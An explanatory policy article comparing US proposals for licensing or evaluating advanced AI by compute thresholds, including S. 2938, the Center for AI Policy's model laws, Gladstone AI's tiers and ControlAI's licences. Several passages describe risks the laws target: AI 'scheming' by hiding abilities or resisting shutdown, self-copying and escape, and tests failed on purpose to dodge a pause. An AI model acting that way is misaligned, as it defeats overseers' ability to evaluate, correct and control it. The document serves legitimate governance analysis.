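Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that the bill would bar a model from the market until it met "required safety criteria". The bill contains no such criteria and bans a release only if the developer has failed to participate or to hand over what the Secretary requested. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* more accurately describes the bill as requiring testing for developers above a compute threshold.

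Suppose the testers found that a system could help a terrorist group attack the power grid. They would report this and recommend precautions, but a developer that had cooperated throughout could ignore the recommendations and release the system the next day. The table compares this arrangement with the licence Altman described in May 2023.

| | Altman's licence | S. 2938 |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | A licence from a new agency | Participation, and material on request |
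| Role of the tests | The model has to pass | They inform the developer and Congress |
| After a bad result | No release | Recommendations; release remains legal |
| Outside audits | Required | Where feasible |
| Grounds for stopping a company later | Failure to meet safety standards | Failure to cooperate |

In September 2023, Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, told the two senators that audits, assessments and certifications were necessary but only "half measures", because companies turn them into box-checking exercises. S. 2938 is open to that criticism. Still, even without a legal ban, a bad report would make it harder for executives to claim later that they hadn't known about a danger, and Congress would learn of the danger through the yearly plans.

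The bill doesn't set a deadline for the department to finish testing or require a developer to wait for the results. A company could therefore join the programme, answer every request and release its system while the tests were still running. But a developer that has not yet answered a request is not in compliance, so officials could delay a release, though not refuse it, by asking for more material that the programme needed.

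The bill also gives no separate starting date for the ban, so the ban would normally apply from enactment, although the programme might not exist for another 90 days. Until then, developers would have to participate in a programme they could not yet join. A court would probably not fine them for that, but starting the ban when the programme opened would have avoided the question. The same problem would arise after seven years, because the bill ends the programme without ending the duty to participate in it.

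### Who and what would be covered

Unlike the Romney group's proposals, S. 2938 doesn't require a model to be general-purpose or intended for a dangerous field. A company that trained a weather-forecasting model with 2 × 10^26 operations would have to enter the programme, and the Energy Department would test whether the model was deceiving its operators.

This makes the rule simple to apply, since nobody has to argue about what "general-purpose" means. It also covers large specialised models that turn out to be dangerous in ways the drafters didn't foresee. But developers of large, harmless systems would still have to participate, and testers would have to spend time on those systems. The bill lets the Secretary choose what material to request, so officials could ask little of a weather model's developer.

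In other respects, the 2025 bill is much narrower than the framework. It leaves out both of the framework's examples, GPT-4 and facial recognition, and nearly every other high-risk use that doesn't involve a very large model.

Measuring compute could also cause disputes. The bill defines "computing power" as the resources used to "train, validate, deploy, and run" AI. The threshold applies to the computing power with which a system "was trained", so the broader definition probably doesn't matter for most developers. But the bill doesn't settle whether fine-tuning or generating synthetic data counts as training.

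The definition of a developer in S. 2938 includes anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" a covered system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. As under S. 5616, a small firm that altered another company's open model could have the same duties as the company that trained it. "Substantially" makes S. 2938 somewhat narrower, but the bill does not define the word. Training a model to write in a company's style may be a minor change, while removing its safeguards is a very large change for safety even though it takes little computing.

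The small firm might also be unable to comply. The Secretary can request the data used to train a system, and a firm that downloaded only the weights would not have the original data. The bill has no exception for material that a developer doesn't possess. Officials could avoid the problem by requesting the data from the original developer, but if they didn't, the firm would risk a fine of at least $1 million a day.

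### Loss of control, scheming and weapons

The programme would estimate the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", a term that covers far more than the misuse risks in S. 5616. The bill lists:

- loss of control;
- a risk that a foreign adversary, terrorist group or other enemy turns the system into a weapon;
- a threat to critical infrastructure;
- a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets;
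- scheming, which means deceiving designers or operators, for instance by hiding abilities or trying to prevent a shutdown;
- an attempt at any of these.

Hawley and Blumenthal included loss of control and scheming among the incidents, addressing the danger that MIRI had found missing from the Romney group's framework. But their definition of loss of control is very broad. It applies when a system behaves contrary to its instructions, departs from its operators' rules or operates beyond its intended scope. This covers both a chatbot that exceeds its operator's 100-word limit and one that copies itself to another computer.

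Taken literally, the definition would make the main measurement useless. Every chatbot sometimes disobeys an instruction, so the likelihood of an incident would be close to 100 percent for all of them. The testers would have to separate serious failures from trivial ones, but the bill includes no scale for this. They could create one, and the bill's instruction to develop standards from test data suggests that the senators expected them to.

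The economic item is harder to test. Red teams can test whether a model will help plan a cyberattack, but not whether it will erode the labour market, because job losses depend on how many employers adopt a system and what they do with it. The item is also ambiguous, because the "and" between its parts could mean that a system must harm civil liberties, competition and labour markets all at once. The sponsors surely meant any one of them, since the announcement from Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), presents civil liberties and labour protections as separate concerns.

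### Support from MIRI

A researcher at MIRI welcomed the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (MIRI, 2025), a post written in a personal capacity. The researcher saw only "a handful of small issues" and was pleased that the senators took superintelligence seriously enough to mention nationalisation. The researcher sees much of the bill's value as preparatory, because officials would learn how to evaluate advanced systems, Congress would receive regular reports, and the United States would have more credibility in negotiating an international agreement. The researcher accepts that the bill would not by itself stop anyone from building superintelligence too early.

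The post recommends two additions. First, the plan for permanent oversight should include how the United States could make sure that other countries were also preventing or managing superintelligence, because it would threaten everyone wherever it was built. According to the post, this would probably require international agreements, and governments would need to be able to verify compliance.

The second is a duty to disclose information before training begins and before a company uses a system internally. MIRI had made a similar point about the Romney group's framework.

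The post is right that the bill doesn't require a company to announce a training run. But the Energy Department may already have some access at that stage, because the duties to participate and to answer requests don't depend on release, and the bill defines a developer to include a person who takes steps to start a training run. If officials learned of a run, they could try to demand information about it. The company could reply that the bill covers only a system that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and that its unfinished model had not reached that amount. That argument would no longer work for a finished model in internal use, though the company might still claim that it hadn't built the model for use in commerce. A short clause requiring notice before training would settle the matter.

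### Regulation in all but name?

Patrick Coyle, who writes a blog about security at chemical facilities, objected to the bill from the other direction. Coyle's *Review* (2025) acknowledges that S. 2938 gives the Energy Department no power to regulate AI developers. But because companies would have to supply information or pay a heavy penalty, he calls the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme" and expects it to turn into active regulation. He adds that nothing in the bill bars the department from regulating.

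The first part of this is hard to dispute. A company that must open its code, data and weights to the government before it can legally sell a product is subject to regulation, even if the government can't reject the product. The sponsors openly want more, since the bill orders a plan for permanent oversight. The lack of a prohibition matters less than Coyle suggests. A federal agency has only the powers Congress gives it, and S. 2938 doesn't give the department the power to set safety standards or refuse a release. Congress would have to pass another law to turn the programme into a licensing system.

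Coyle also notes that the bill doesn't limit how the department may share what it collects, on its own initiative or under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. That Act exempts trade secrets and classified information, so a rival could not get a company's weights just by requesting them. Theft is a more serious danger because the department could end up holding the weights of many of the country's most capable models, and the bill sets no security requirements for storing them. S. 5616 at least required developers to protect their own weights.

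S. 2938 also provides no new funding, as Coyle points out. The Romney group's bill authorised money for an office that would mainly have reviewed companies' own tests. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would have the Energy Department do the testing itself, with expert red teams and classified facilities, and pay for it from its existing budget. Blumenthal had warned in 2023 that companies would outmatch any agency without its own money and scientists. Under his bill, the department might not get either until Congress acted on the department's first plan.

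## How did the Center for AI Policy's model laws grade duties by compute?

The Center for AI Policy's model law of April 2024 set its first threshold at 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the figure in the two Senate bills. A developer above that threshold would have had to register and run monthly tests. If the tests showed a highly capable system, the developer would have needed government permits to train it, keep its weights and release it. The Center's 2025 rewrite would have exempted developers who spent less than $1 billion on training and required the rest to pass a private audit before getting a permit to release a model.

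According to its *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), the Center for AI Policy posted the first text in March 2024 as a counterpart to one part of Gladstone AI's action plan. The formal launch came on April 9. In the announcement, *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Jason Green-Lowe argued that private companies lack the right incentives to fully address the danger. He wanted Congress to regulate the most advanced systems and let the government step in quickly in an emergency.

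### Four levels of concern

The law would have created a new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, whose head the president would appoint with Senate confirmation. The agency would have dealt with AI systems according to four levels of concern. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) went through the text clause by clause in *RTFB* and quoted its main definitions.

| Level | Which systems | Main duties |
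|---|---|---|
| Low concern (Tier 1) | No capabilities likely to pose major security risks; initially, under 10^24 operations in the final training run | None |
| Medium concern (Tier 2) | A small chance of gaining such a capability; initially, 10^24 operations or more, unless a higher tier applies | Registration before training, then monthly tests |
| High concern (Tier 3) | At least one capability that could pose major security risks, or capabilities at or very near the frontier | Permits for hardware, training, weights and deployment |
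| Extremely high concern | The agency would write the definition within 12 months | The agency would write deployment rules within 30 months |

Compute mainly determines a system's starting tier, and so whether its developer has to register before training. After that, scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, matter more. A Tier 2 system that scores 80 percent on any one of a list of benchmarks moves into Tier 3, whether its developer has used 10^24 operations or fifty times as many.

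Nobody has to test a Tier 1 system, so a system can move up this way only from Tier 2. A dangerous system built with 9 × 10^23 operations would not meet the general definition of a low-concern system, but the initial rule would still treat it as one until the agency changed the rule. The words "final training run" sensibly exclude failed experiments, but a developer who trains a model in several stages could argue that only the last stage counts.

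A system can also belong in Tier 3 because its capabilities are "at or very near the frontier of AI development". The drafters reasoned that nobody yet fully understands the threats from such systems. This criterion covers every leading company's newest model, even if it turns out to be harmless. An older model no longer qualifies once its rivals surpass it. The 80 percent score, however, stays fixed unless the agency revises it, so ordinary models would keep reaching it as they improved.

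For the top level, the drafters only listed what the agency should take into account:

- whether the system's architecture is fundamentally safe;
- whether its developer has a mathematical proof that it is robustly aligned;
- whether it is inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction;
- whether it is inherently unable to copy itself and survive on its own;
- whether it is inherently unable to speed up science or engineering enough to threaten national security.

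Mowshowitz answered no to every item, though he allowed that some future method might produce a safe architecture or a proof. A system that passed the last three would not be extremely dangerous. In practice, this level would therefore have banned the release of extremely dangerous systems until safety research caught up. He accepted that some such limit was necessary but complained that the Center had left the threshold blank, so nobody could tell whether the ban would cover far too much or far too little.

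### Was 10^24 too low?

Mowshowitz thought the threshold for Tier 2 should have been higher. By Clark's method, a run of 10^24 operations costs about $690,000, which many start-ups could afford. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took almost a third as many operations. A developer with 1,000 H100 chips could finish the run in about two weeks, before the first monthly test was due.

A low threshold does less harm when the duties attached to it are light. Registering a plan and running some tests each month is far less burdensome than applying for a licence, and it gives officials a chance to notice a small model that does unexpectedly well. But the duties stay light only if the benchmarks are hard, because small developers would soon reach 80 percent on an easy one and need permits designed for the largest companies in the field.

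### Four permits

A developer with a Tier 3 system would have needed a separate permit at each of four stages:

- **Hardware.** The permit covers one particular collection of equipment, and a substantial addition needs a new application.
- **Training.** The permit covers one system, with the features that the developer listed in the application.
- **Model weights.** The permit allows the holder to possess one particular set of weights.
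- **Deployment.** The permit covers the final version of a model and a specific set of users. Substantially changing either means applying again.

Systems that already existed would have been exempt. The rules for new ones relied heavily on vague terms. A developer who wanted to add a "feature" after getting a training permit would have had to reapply, but Mowshowitz couldn't tell what counted as a feature. He asked Google's Gemini model to interpret the clause. Under its interpretation, a new button for clearing the chat history might have needed a permit, while an improvement in a model's speed or efficiency, which matters more for safety, would not have.

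A panel of three judges, chosen at random from a pool that the agency appointed, would have decided each application with help from private technical experts. The panel would have had 60 days, although the drafters allowed for the agency being too busy to meet the deadline. It could approve an application, refuse it, attach conditions or ask for revisions. It could also require outside audits, limits on compute or liability insurance.

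The judges would have scored each application on several considerations. For training, these included the capabilities the developer intended the system to have, the developer's explanation of why those capabilities were safe, and a theory predicting how they would develop. The developer would also have had to set a maximum compute budget, plan to halt training if the results departed from its predictions, and guard against the model escaping during training. For deployment, the judges would have looked for evidence that the system was robustly aligned and considered whether it could spread on its own, advance AI, or help someone make a biological weapon. MIRI asked the Romney group for roughly similar checks.

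### One training run

Suppose a company plans a general-purpose model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens. Training it would take 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations. That is well below the 10^26 needed for either Senate bill to cover the model, but twelve times the Center's threshold.

Before training, the company registers who is doing the work, the most compute it will use, the model's purpose, and where the training will happen, including any cloud service. It must also give the model's final benchmark scores. Mowshowitz found this odd, since the model doesn't exist yet. The drafters may have meant predicted scores.

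The company rents 2,000 H100 chips. At the speed and price Clark assumed, the run should take about 87 days and cost $8.3 million. After the first month, the model's best score on the listed benchmarks is 65 percent, and training continues. After the second month, it scores 82 percent on one of them. The company has to report the result and stop training, with more than two-thirds of the run done.

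It now needs a training permit to continue. Read literally, the law also requires the company to get a permit for the weights it already holds and another for its hardware. If the panel takes the full 60 days and the company keeps renting idle chips, it would pay about $5.8 million in rent, or 70 percent of the planned cost of the whole run. A sensible company that expected a high score would therefore apply for its permits before it started. The 80 percent rule would mostly affect developers whose models did better than they had predicted, and an unexpectedly high score is a good reason to pause.

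A company could try to avoid the pause by making its model fail the tests on purpose. The Center's text made both this and using or improving a frontier model without a permit misdemeanours, punishable by six months to a year in prison. Training a model after the panel had refused a permit was a felony, punishable by 10 to 25 years. Mowshowitz supported long sentences for people who knowingly defied the agency, but he thought faking a low score should be a felony too. He also pointed out that a developer who never applied for a permit would face a much lighter penalty than one who applied, was refused and went ahead anyway.

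If the panel refuses the permit, the company can go to an appeal board, which may consider the case afresh, and then to the courts. Mowshowitz thought this was backwards, because criminal courts give defendants extra chances to avoid the worst mistake, punishing an innocent person, whereas the worst mistake here is to approve a dangerous model. Jules Robins, who read the bill at Mowshowitz's request, by contrast thought its structure favoured refusing permits and praised it for that. Robins also liked that a second official could legally challenge an agency head who was not cautious enough.

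### Permits by score

The judges would have based some of the marks on the applicant rather than the model, considering the company's resources, abilities and reputation, and its "demonstrated ability to forecast capabilities". New companies have little reputation and no record of forecasts.

Mowshowitz objected to this more than to anything else in the permit system. He argued that a company could spend heavily on a model, try to collect as many points as possible and still not know what would get it approved. Officials could favour insiders, shut out newcomers or refuse a permit to someone they disliked, and he gave Elon Musk as a possible example. He wanted many of the considerations to become fixed requirements.

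He admitted that fixed requirements also have a drawback. If officials can't consider whether a developer is reckless or looking for loopholes, the rules have to be strict enough to stop one who is, and every other developer has to follow the same rules. Discretion lets an agency go easier on careful companies, but only if its officials are competent and fair. Robins similarly said that the bill relied heavily on top officials embracing its purpose.

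The drafters tried to attract such officials by letting the agency hire faster than usual and pay many of its staff 150 percent of base pay. But senior staff could not own AI stocks, have worked at a frontier company in the previous three years, or lobby for three years after leaving. These restrictions guard against favouritism but also exclude many of the people who know most about training large models.

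### Could an open model get a permit?

The drafters wanted the judges to treat open models fairly. Judges would have had to weigh the benefits of open development against the risk that nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once it is public, and they could not have made automatic decisions. Open-source applicants would not have paid the application fee.

The deployment criteria require safeguards that a developer can't provide after publishing a model's weights. It can't trace what people do with the copies, keep them out of countries with weak safety laws, prevent harmful modifications or shut the model down. Evidence of alignment also means little, since fine-tuning can undo the alignment. By Mowshowitz's count, an open model would fail five of the eight criteria. He thought the drafters should have said explicitly that high-concern models could not be open.

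His conclusion follows from the criteria, but it depends on every Tier 3 model being dangerous. The frontier condition and the 80 percent score could both bring in models that aren't, and a ban on open weights would be hard to justify for those models. A panel could use its discretion to approve such a model despite the low marks, because the drafters refused to allow automatic decisions.

### The charge of prior restraint

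Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the proposal an "outlandish, unprecedented, and abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". A prior restraint is a government measure that stops speech before it happens, and American courts rarely allow one. His objection depends on whether training a model, or at least publishing one, counts as speech, which is disputed.

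Mowshowitz granted that critics of this kind often point to real problems, but complained that they "cry wolf all the time", so their warnings don't help anyone tell a plainly unconstitutional bill from a merely doubtful one. He didn't answer the legal argument itself. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a legal analysis of rules that require approval for AI models, answers it more usefully, concluding that effective regulation is possible but needs careful design to avoid First Amendment, administrative law and other challenges.

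The Supreme Court has required narrow and definite standards for licensing speech, because an official with wide discretion can silence people he dislikes. The scoring system was a weakness by that standard. If a court decided that publishing a model was speech, a permit that depended partly on the applicant's reputation would be difficult to defend. The hardware permit would be safer, since owning chips isn't speech.

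Matt Mittelsteadt, another critic, objected to a clause on what courts should do if they found part of the text unconstitutional. They were to amend that part, rather than strike it down, so that it reduced major security risks as far as the Constitution allowed. Mowshowitz disliked the clause at first but later decided it was good law because it preserved Congress's intent. The clause might not have worked, since federal judges generally regard rewriting a statute as Congress's job.

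Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute called the proposal the most authoritarian piece of technology legislation he had read, and accused its drafters of trying to use the agency's rulemaking provisions to get around Congress and the courts. Mowshowitz agreed with him about one of those provisions.

### Weather forecasts and self-driving cars

Many AI systems use a lot of computing for a narrow purpose, so the Center proposed a fast-track application form for them, less than two pages long and with no fee. The text's examples of systems that should qualify include self-driving cars, fraud detection, weather forecasting, economic forecasting, search engines and image generators. For a large weather model, the fast track is stricter than the exemption in the April 2024 Senate framework but less demanding than the full testing in S. 2938.

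Its weakness is that it sorts systems by purpose, which doesn't limit what they can do. Robins gave the example of a model that predicts supply and demand. To do this well enough, the model might have to learn to forecast much of what happens in the world, making it broadly capable even though it still qualified as a narrow tool. Mowshowitz was uneasy about image generators for a similar reason. He wanted a short form for developers who could show that their work created no new dangers, whatever its intended use.

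### Emergency powers

The president could have declared an emergency for up to a year if AI threatened national security. Extending it would have required congressional approval. During an emergency, the government could have suspended permits, seized model weights, restricted access to hardware or halted all frontier AI work. It could also have taken other lawful steps that the agency's head considered necessary to counter an imminent major risk.

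Mowshowitz disliked emergency powers in general but defended these. He asked what critics would want a president to do about an AI system that posed an imminent threat, and doubted that waiting for Congress to pass a law was a serious answer. He expected a president to act anyway and preferred that the law say how. The power to take "other actions" is the weak point, because it gives officials considerable discretion when courts and Congress are least able to check them.

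### The 2025 rewrite

On April 29, 2025, the Center published a much narrower text, the Responsible AI Act of 2025. According to the Center's announcement, it exempts developers who spend less than $1 billion on training and developers of narrow AI with limited applications (Center for AI Policy, 2025). The company with the $8.3 million training run would have had no duties unless its total training spending reached $1 billion.

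The rewrite's definition of a frontier system still uses a compute figure of 10^26 operations in some cases, along with other requirements, and the new agency could have updated that figure by regulation. The compute figure helps identify the model, while the spending test applies to the developer and excludes far more. At Clark's prices, $1 billion buys about 1.4 × 10^27 operations, so a company could have trained one model of 10^26 operations, or even ten, and remained exempt. A spending limit also loosens as computing gets cheaper, because the same money pays for a larger model each year.

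Before releasing a frontier system, a developer would have needed independent auditors to certify that its safeguards were sufficient to prevent a catastrophe. A new office, the Frontier AI Administration, would then have reviewed the audit, and could have demanded further safeguards before issuing a deployment permit or refused the permit if it found the audit unsatisfactory. The developer would still have needed the government's permission, as in 2024, but private auditors would have done most of the testing, rather than the developer or a federal department.

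Green-Lowe explained in May 2025 that the Center made the change because it wanted a "more Republican-friendly scheme" that relied more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy and administrative law. By then, Republicans controlled the White House and both chambers of Congress.

He also argued that mandatory audits would give outside evaluators more bargaining power. Some developers already hired evaluators voluntarily, but many companies gave them only a preview version of a model, or too little time. If a company couldn't release its model without a satisfactory audit, auditors could insist on proper access and report everything that worried them.

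The system works only if auditors are willing to report problems. If developers choose and pay them, an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The government's review is meant to correct for that, so the system depends on a small office being able to recognise a poor audit. The Center proposed special hiring powers to attract people with that ability.

The rewrite would also have required the largest data centres to meet minimum security standards and check who their customers were, and wholesalers to report sales of 100 or more specialised AI chips in a quarter. Green-Lowe wanted the government to know who was accumulating chips, partly so that it could halt AI development if it chose to. The Center itself wasn't asking for a halt. He wrote that when its staff raised a ban or pause on superintelligence research, congressional aides gave them blank stares and quickly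 ended the meeting, but aides invited them back when they proposed mandatory audits.

The 2025 version also narrowed liability, at least for private lawsuits. The 2024 text made developers strictly liable for harm, with few exceptions, and let private parties sue. The 2025 version let groups of people sue over an AI disaster only if they had suffered at least $1 billion in tangible damage. Green-Lowe saw liability as a supplement to the permit, because a company will always know things about its model that the government doesn't, and the threat of a lawsuit gives it a reason to act on that knowledge.

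He rejected the objection that such a law would help China overtake the United States, arguing that it would do the opposite. He thought much of China's progress came from following and reverse-engineering American work, so better security would slow China more than careful audits would slow American companies. He suggested that fully testing a model might take three extra weeks. The security rules would make it harder to steal weights or buy computing time under a false name, but they would not stop Chinese developers from learning from published research or openly released models.

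The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) describes the rewrite as ambitious by the standards of Congress but "something like the minimum set of policies" needed to give humanity a reasonable chance of survival. The Center offered to help any office that wanted to take up only part of it, and said it didn't need the credit.

Even as a minimum requirement, a permit for deployment could come too late to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, because one could begin inside a company before it releases anything. Green-Lowe listed such explosions among the three main risks. The rewrite's emergency powers would have let the government act against a system that was escaping human control. Green-Lowe expected these powers to help if the crisis took days or weeks to develop, but conceded that some explosions would be too fast for any realistic government response.

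## What tiers did Gladstone AI and ControlAI propose?

Gladstone AI's action plan of early 2024 included an example of a four-tier system that would have made it illegal to train a model with more than 10^25 operations. In 2025, ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, used the same number as its threshold for requiring a training licence. Both proposals are policy plans and contain no bill text.

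### The State Department's commission

The State Department commissioned the plan, *Defense in Depth*, in November 2022 from Gladstone, a four-person company that briefs officials on AI, and it became public on March 11, 2024, according to GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*. The contract was worth $250,000 and the plan is 247 pages long, according to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*. Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) note on the plan's first page that the views are their own and not those of the department or the US government.

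Gladstone AI spent thirteen months on the work and consulted more than 200 people in governments, cloud companies, safety organisations and AI companies. It was concerned that someone would turn advanced AI into a weapon and that developers would lose control of it. Under its plan, the executive branch would first introduce interim safeguards and controls on the chip supply. Congress would then create a Frontier AI Systems Administration to license the development and release of models. The Center for AI Policy later drafted its permits for the same agency.

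### From warning time to a compute limit

Harris and colleagues base their compute limits on the AI breakout timeline, which is how long someone would take to train, from scratch, a model as good as the best existing one. (Arms-control experts use "breakout time" for how long a country would need to produce the material for a nuclear bomb.) Emergency planners would work out how much warning the government needed to respond to a threat, and the regulator would set compute limits to match. The plan's example aims for 18 months to train an equivalent of GPT-4, under worst-case assumptions.

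This calculation illustrates the principle, though it does not come from the plan. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train. If the law let developers train models of up to 10^24 operations without a licence, a developer with enough chips to finish such a run in a month would need 21 months to secretly reproduce GPT-4 on them. If the limit were 10^25, a developer that could finish a run at the limit in a month would need about two months. A regulator that wanted 18 months of warning would therefore set the limit slightly above 10^24.

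Worst-case assumptions lower the limit. If the developer could match GPT-4 with a fifth of the compute, the 21 months would fall to about four.

Someone who steals or downloads the weights of a model like GPT-4 can skip the training, so their breakout time is zero. This helps explain the plan's most contested recommendation, that the authorities should urgently consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with jail sentences for violations. Edouard Harris, the lead author, told TIME that open source was generally very good for the world, but he shared MIRI's worry about how easily users can remove an open model's safeguards. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, sympathised with the concern but asked whether the open-source community would move to Europe.

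Better algorithms also shorten the breakout time, so the plan suggests that the agency explore blocking the publication of research that makes training more efficient. One of its examples of such research is FlashAttention, a faster way of doing one of the main calculations inside a language model. The plan concedes that blocking publication could hurt the American AI industry and might not be feasible. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On the Gladstone Report* (2024), understood the motive but thought the proposal went too far.

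A legal limit doesn't slow down a developer who is willing to break the law, unless that developer also has trouble getting chips. The plan treats hardware control as possibly the most important safeguard. It proposes that the government look into granting export licences only for chips with built-in technology that can reveal a large training run.

### The example tiers

The example divides models into four bands, each covering a tenfold range of compute except the lowest and the highest.

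| Tier | Training compute | Treatment | Models of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 10^23 | Largely free of oversight | Models much smaller than GPT-3 |
| 2 | 10^23 to 10^24 | A benchmark test | GPT-3 |
| 3 | 10^24 to 10^25 | Government permission, and strict security for the weights | GPT-3.5 |
| 4 | Above 10^25 | No training allowed | GPT-4, Gemini Ultra |

The Tier 2 test is meant to find small models with unexpectedly strong abilities. The developer runs the model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 academic and professional subjects, and a score of 70 percent moves the model into Tier 3. As in the Center for AI Policy's model law, Tier 1 developers don't have to run the test.

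Tier 3 is for safety checks and for keeping models out of the wrong hands. TIME reported that companies would need permission to train and release models above a second limit, lower than the one for the ban. Tier 3 appears to begin at this lower limit. A developer could also choose to enter Tier 3 to protect itself from strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was not careless. Mowshowitz saw this as an alternative to very low thresholds, because developers could judge for themselves whether a model was dangerous and pay if they were wrong.

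Tier 4 bans models of this size because Harris and colleagues considered them too likely to escape human control if built with existing methods. They hoped the ban would also ease the race between developers, since a company has less reason to hurry if its rivals can't legally exceed the limit either. The agency could raise the limit once there was enough evidence that the most advanced models were safe.

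### Were the limits too low?

Mowshowitz liked the structure but thought the numbers were far too aggressive, and he saw no evidence strong enough to justify them. Tier 4 would have covered GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, which people were already using, and just barely Inflection-2, from a smaller company. It would also have been illegal to train Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released four months after the plan came out.

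He also pointed out that the government would have had no good way to treat existing models. Leaving them on the market while banning new ones of the same size would give their owners a permanent monopoly, and withdrawing them would take away products in daily use. He expected limits this low to seriously harm American competitiveness and drive development abroad, though mostly to Britain and other friendly countries rather than China. He would have started Tier 2 at 10^24 and Tier 3 probably at 10^26. For the ban, he thought 10^27 was the lowest realistic figure and 10^28 was more likely.

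TIME reported instead that the agency could, for example, set the ban "just above" the compute used for GPT-4 and Gemini. A limit of 10^25 would be below that level if GPT-4 took twice as much. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's training compute, so the two accounts may differ because of how it was estimated. Under either account, the ban would have covered the next generation of models.

Edouard Harris replied to Mowshowitz that all the numbers were illustrations, not recommendations, and only showed how a regulator could calculate a consistent set of limits. He wrote that the field was moving so fast that any specific figure might soon be out of date, which was also why the plan would give the agency wide freedom to write its own rules. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but said people would treat the numbers as a proposal anyway, so the warning had to appear wherever someone might see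 them. He thought an author's example numbers should be the ones the author would actually choose.

Harris is right about the text, since the executive summary also says that regulators should set their own thresholds. But a regulator couldn't raise the numbers much and still get 18 months of warning. By the same simple arithmetic as before, a developer equipped to complete an unlicensed run of just under 10^26 operations in a month could reproduce GPT-4 in about six days. To allow larger runs without a licence, the government would have to accept less warning or stop worrying about who has a model like GPT-4. Mowshowitz chose the second, doubting that there was any practical way to keep such models from becoming widely available.

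### ControlAI's three licences

ControlAI sent its proposal, *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), to the White House on March 14, 2025, in answer to a request for ideas for the Trump administration's AI action plan. The proposal recommends turning the US AI Safety Institute, then a testing body inside the Department of Commerce, into an independent regulator called the US AI Security Institute. Commissioners from both parties would run it, as they do the Securities and Exchange Commission, and fees from regulated companies could fund it.

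Under ControlAI's proposal, a developer would need a training licence for any model above 10^25 operations, the same threshold as the European Union's AI Act. By Clark's method, a run of that size costs about $6.9 million. The applicant would have to submit a detailed plan for managing the model's risks, including how to shut the model down if the risks became unacceptable. ControlAI doesn't say how good the plan has to be, so the regulator would have to decide when to refuse one.

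ControlAI's compute licence would apply to cloud companies and data centres that can perform more than 10^17 operations per second. They would have to track their hardware and verify their customers' identities, to prevent anyone from using their chips for an unlicensed training run. Biden's order set its reporting threshold for clusters a thousand times higher. About 100 H100 chips would reach ControlAI's threshold, so some universities would probably need a licence.

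The low limit makes it hard to avoid the training licence by using a small data centre. A centre just below the limit would need more than three years at full speed to perform 10^25 operations, and almost seven to reproduce GPT-4. But five or more such centres, working together at full speed, could reproduce GPT-4 within Gladstone's 18 months. Under ControlAI's proposal, only the training licence could stop them, and the regulator might not know they were working together.

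The third licence would cover companies that build applications on a licensed model. They would have to declare what the application is for and which sectors it will serve. ControlAI wanted to stop a company from building a dangerous general-purpose model and then seeking approval for only one narrow use. Approval would be automatic if the application closely resembled a licensed one and added no significant capabilities, although a medical product, for example, would still need the usual medical approvals. This exception matters because thousands of companies may build on one popular model, and most of them add little risk.

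### Bans below the threshold

ControlAI would also have banned four things regardless of how much compute a developer used:

- AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks;
- AI without a safety case, meaning a sound argument that it will not use its dangerous capabilities;
- AI that escapes its assigned environment, or connects to outside systems in ways that the regulator considers unsafe;
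- AI that improves or develops other AI.

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, an undated version of the proposal, has an extra negative in the second rule. Read literally, the rule permits only systems for which nobody can make a safety case. The version sent to the White House states the rule correctly.

The fourth ban is the broadest. ControlAI wanted to prevent AI from improving itself faster than people could follow, but taken literally, the ban would also stop an engineer from using a coding assistant to fix a bug in another model's training software. A usable law would have to distinguish that kind of help from AI that does the research itself.

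The proposal to the White House doesn't list penalties for breaking these bans. A version written for any country, also titled *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, would let the regulator withdraw a developer's licences, delete its systems and pursue criminal charges.

### The same number for different purposes

Gladstone's example and ControlAI's proposal both set a threshold at 10^25, but setting it too low would do more harm under Gladstone's, because the law would ban useful models. Under ControlAI's, more developers would have to write risk plans and wait for approval, which is a real burden, but they could still train their models. A low threshold is therefore easier to justify for ControlAI's requirements than for a ban, which needs much stronger evidence.

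ControlAI proposed banning systems based on their capabilities. This addresses the dangers it feared more directly than a compute ban would, and it would not prohibit a model just for being large. But no one can test a system for a forbidden capability until the system exists, whereas a compute ban applies before training starts. The training licence is meant to address this problem by letting the regulator examine a developer's plans in advance.

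Officials also cannot derive a threshold from ControlAI's purpose as they can from Gladstone's. *A Narrow Path*, the broader plan behind the licences, aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. The threshold must therefore be well below the compute needed for superintelligence, which nobody knows. The proposal to the White House gives no calculation for 10^25. Officials can at least test a number from Gladstone's method by asking whether 18 months is enough time and whether the assumptions about chips and algorithms are realistic.

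### From plans to bills

ControlAI has since also drafted bills for both Britain and the United States, according to its *The Direct Institutional Plan*. In 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the British one in Parliament as a private member's bill, a kind that very rarely becomes law, according to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

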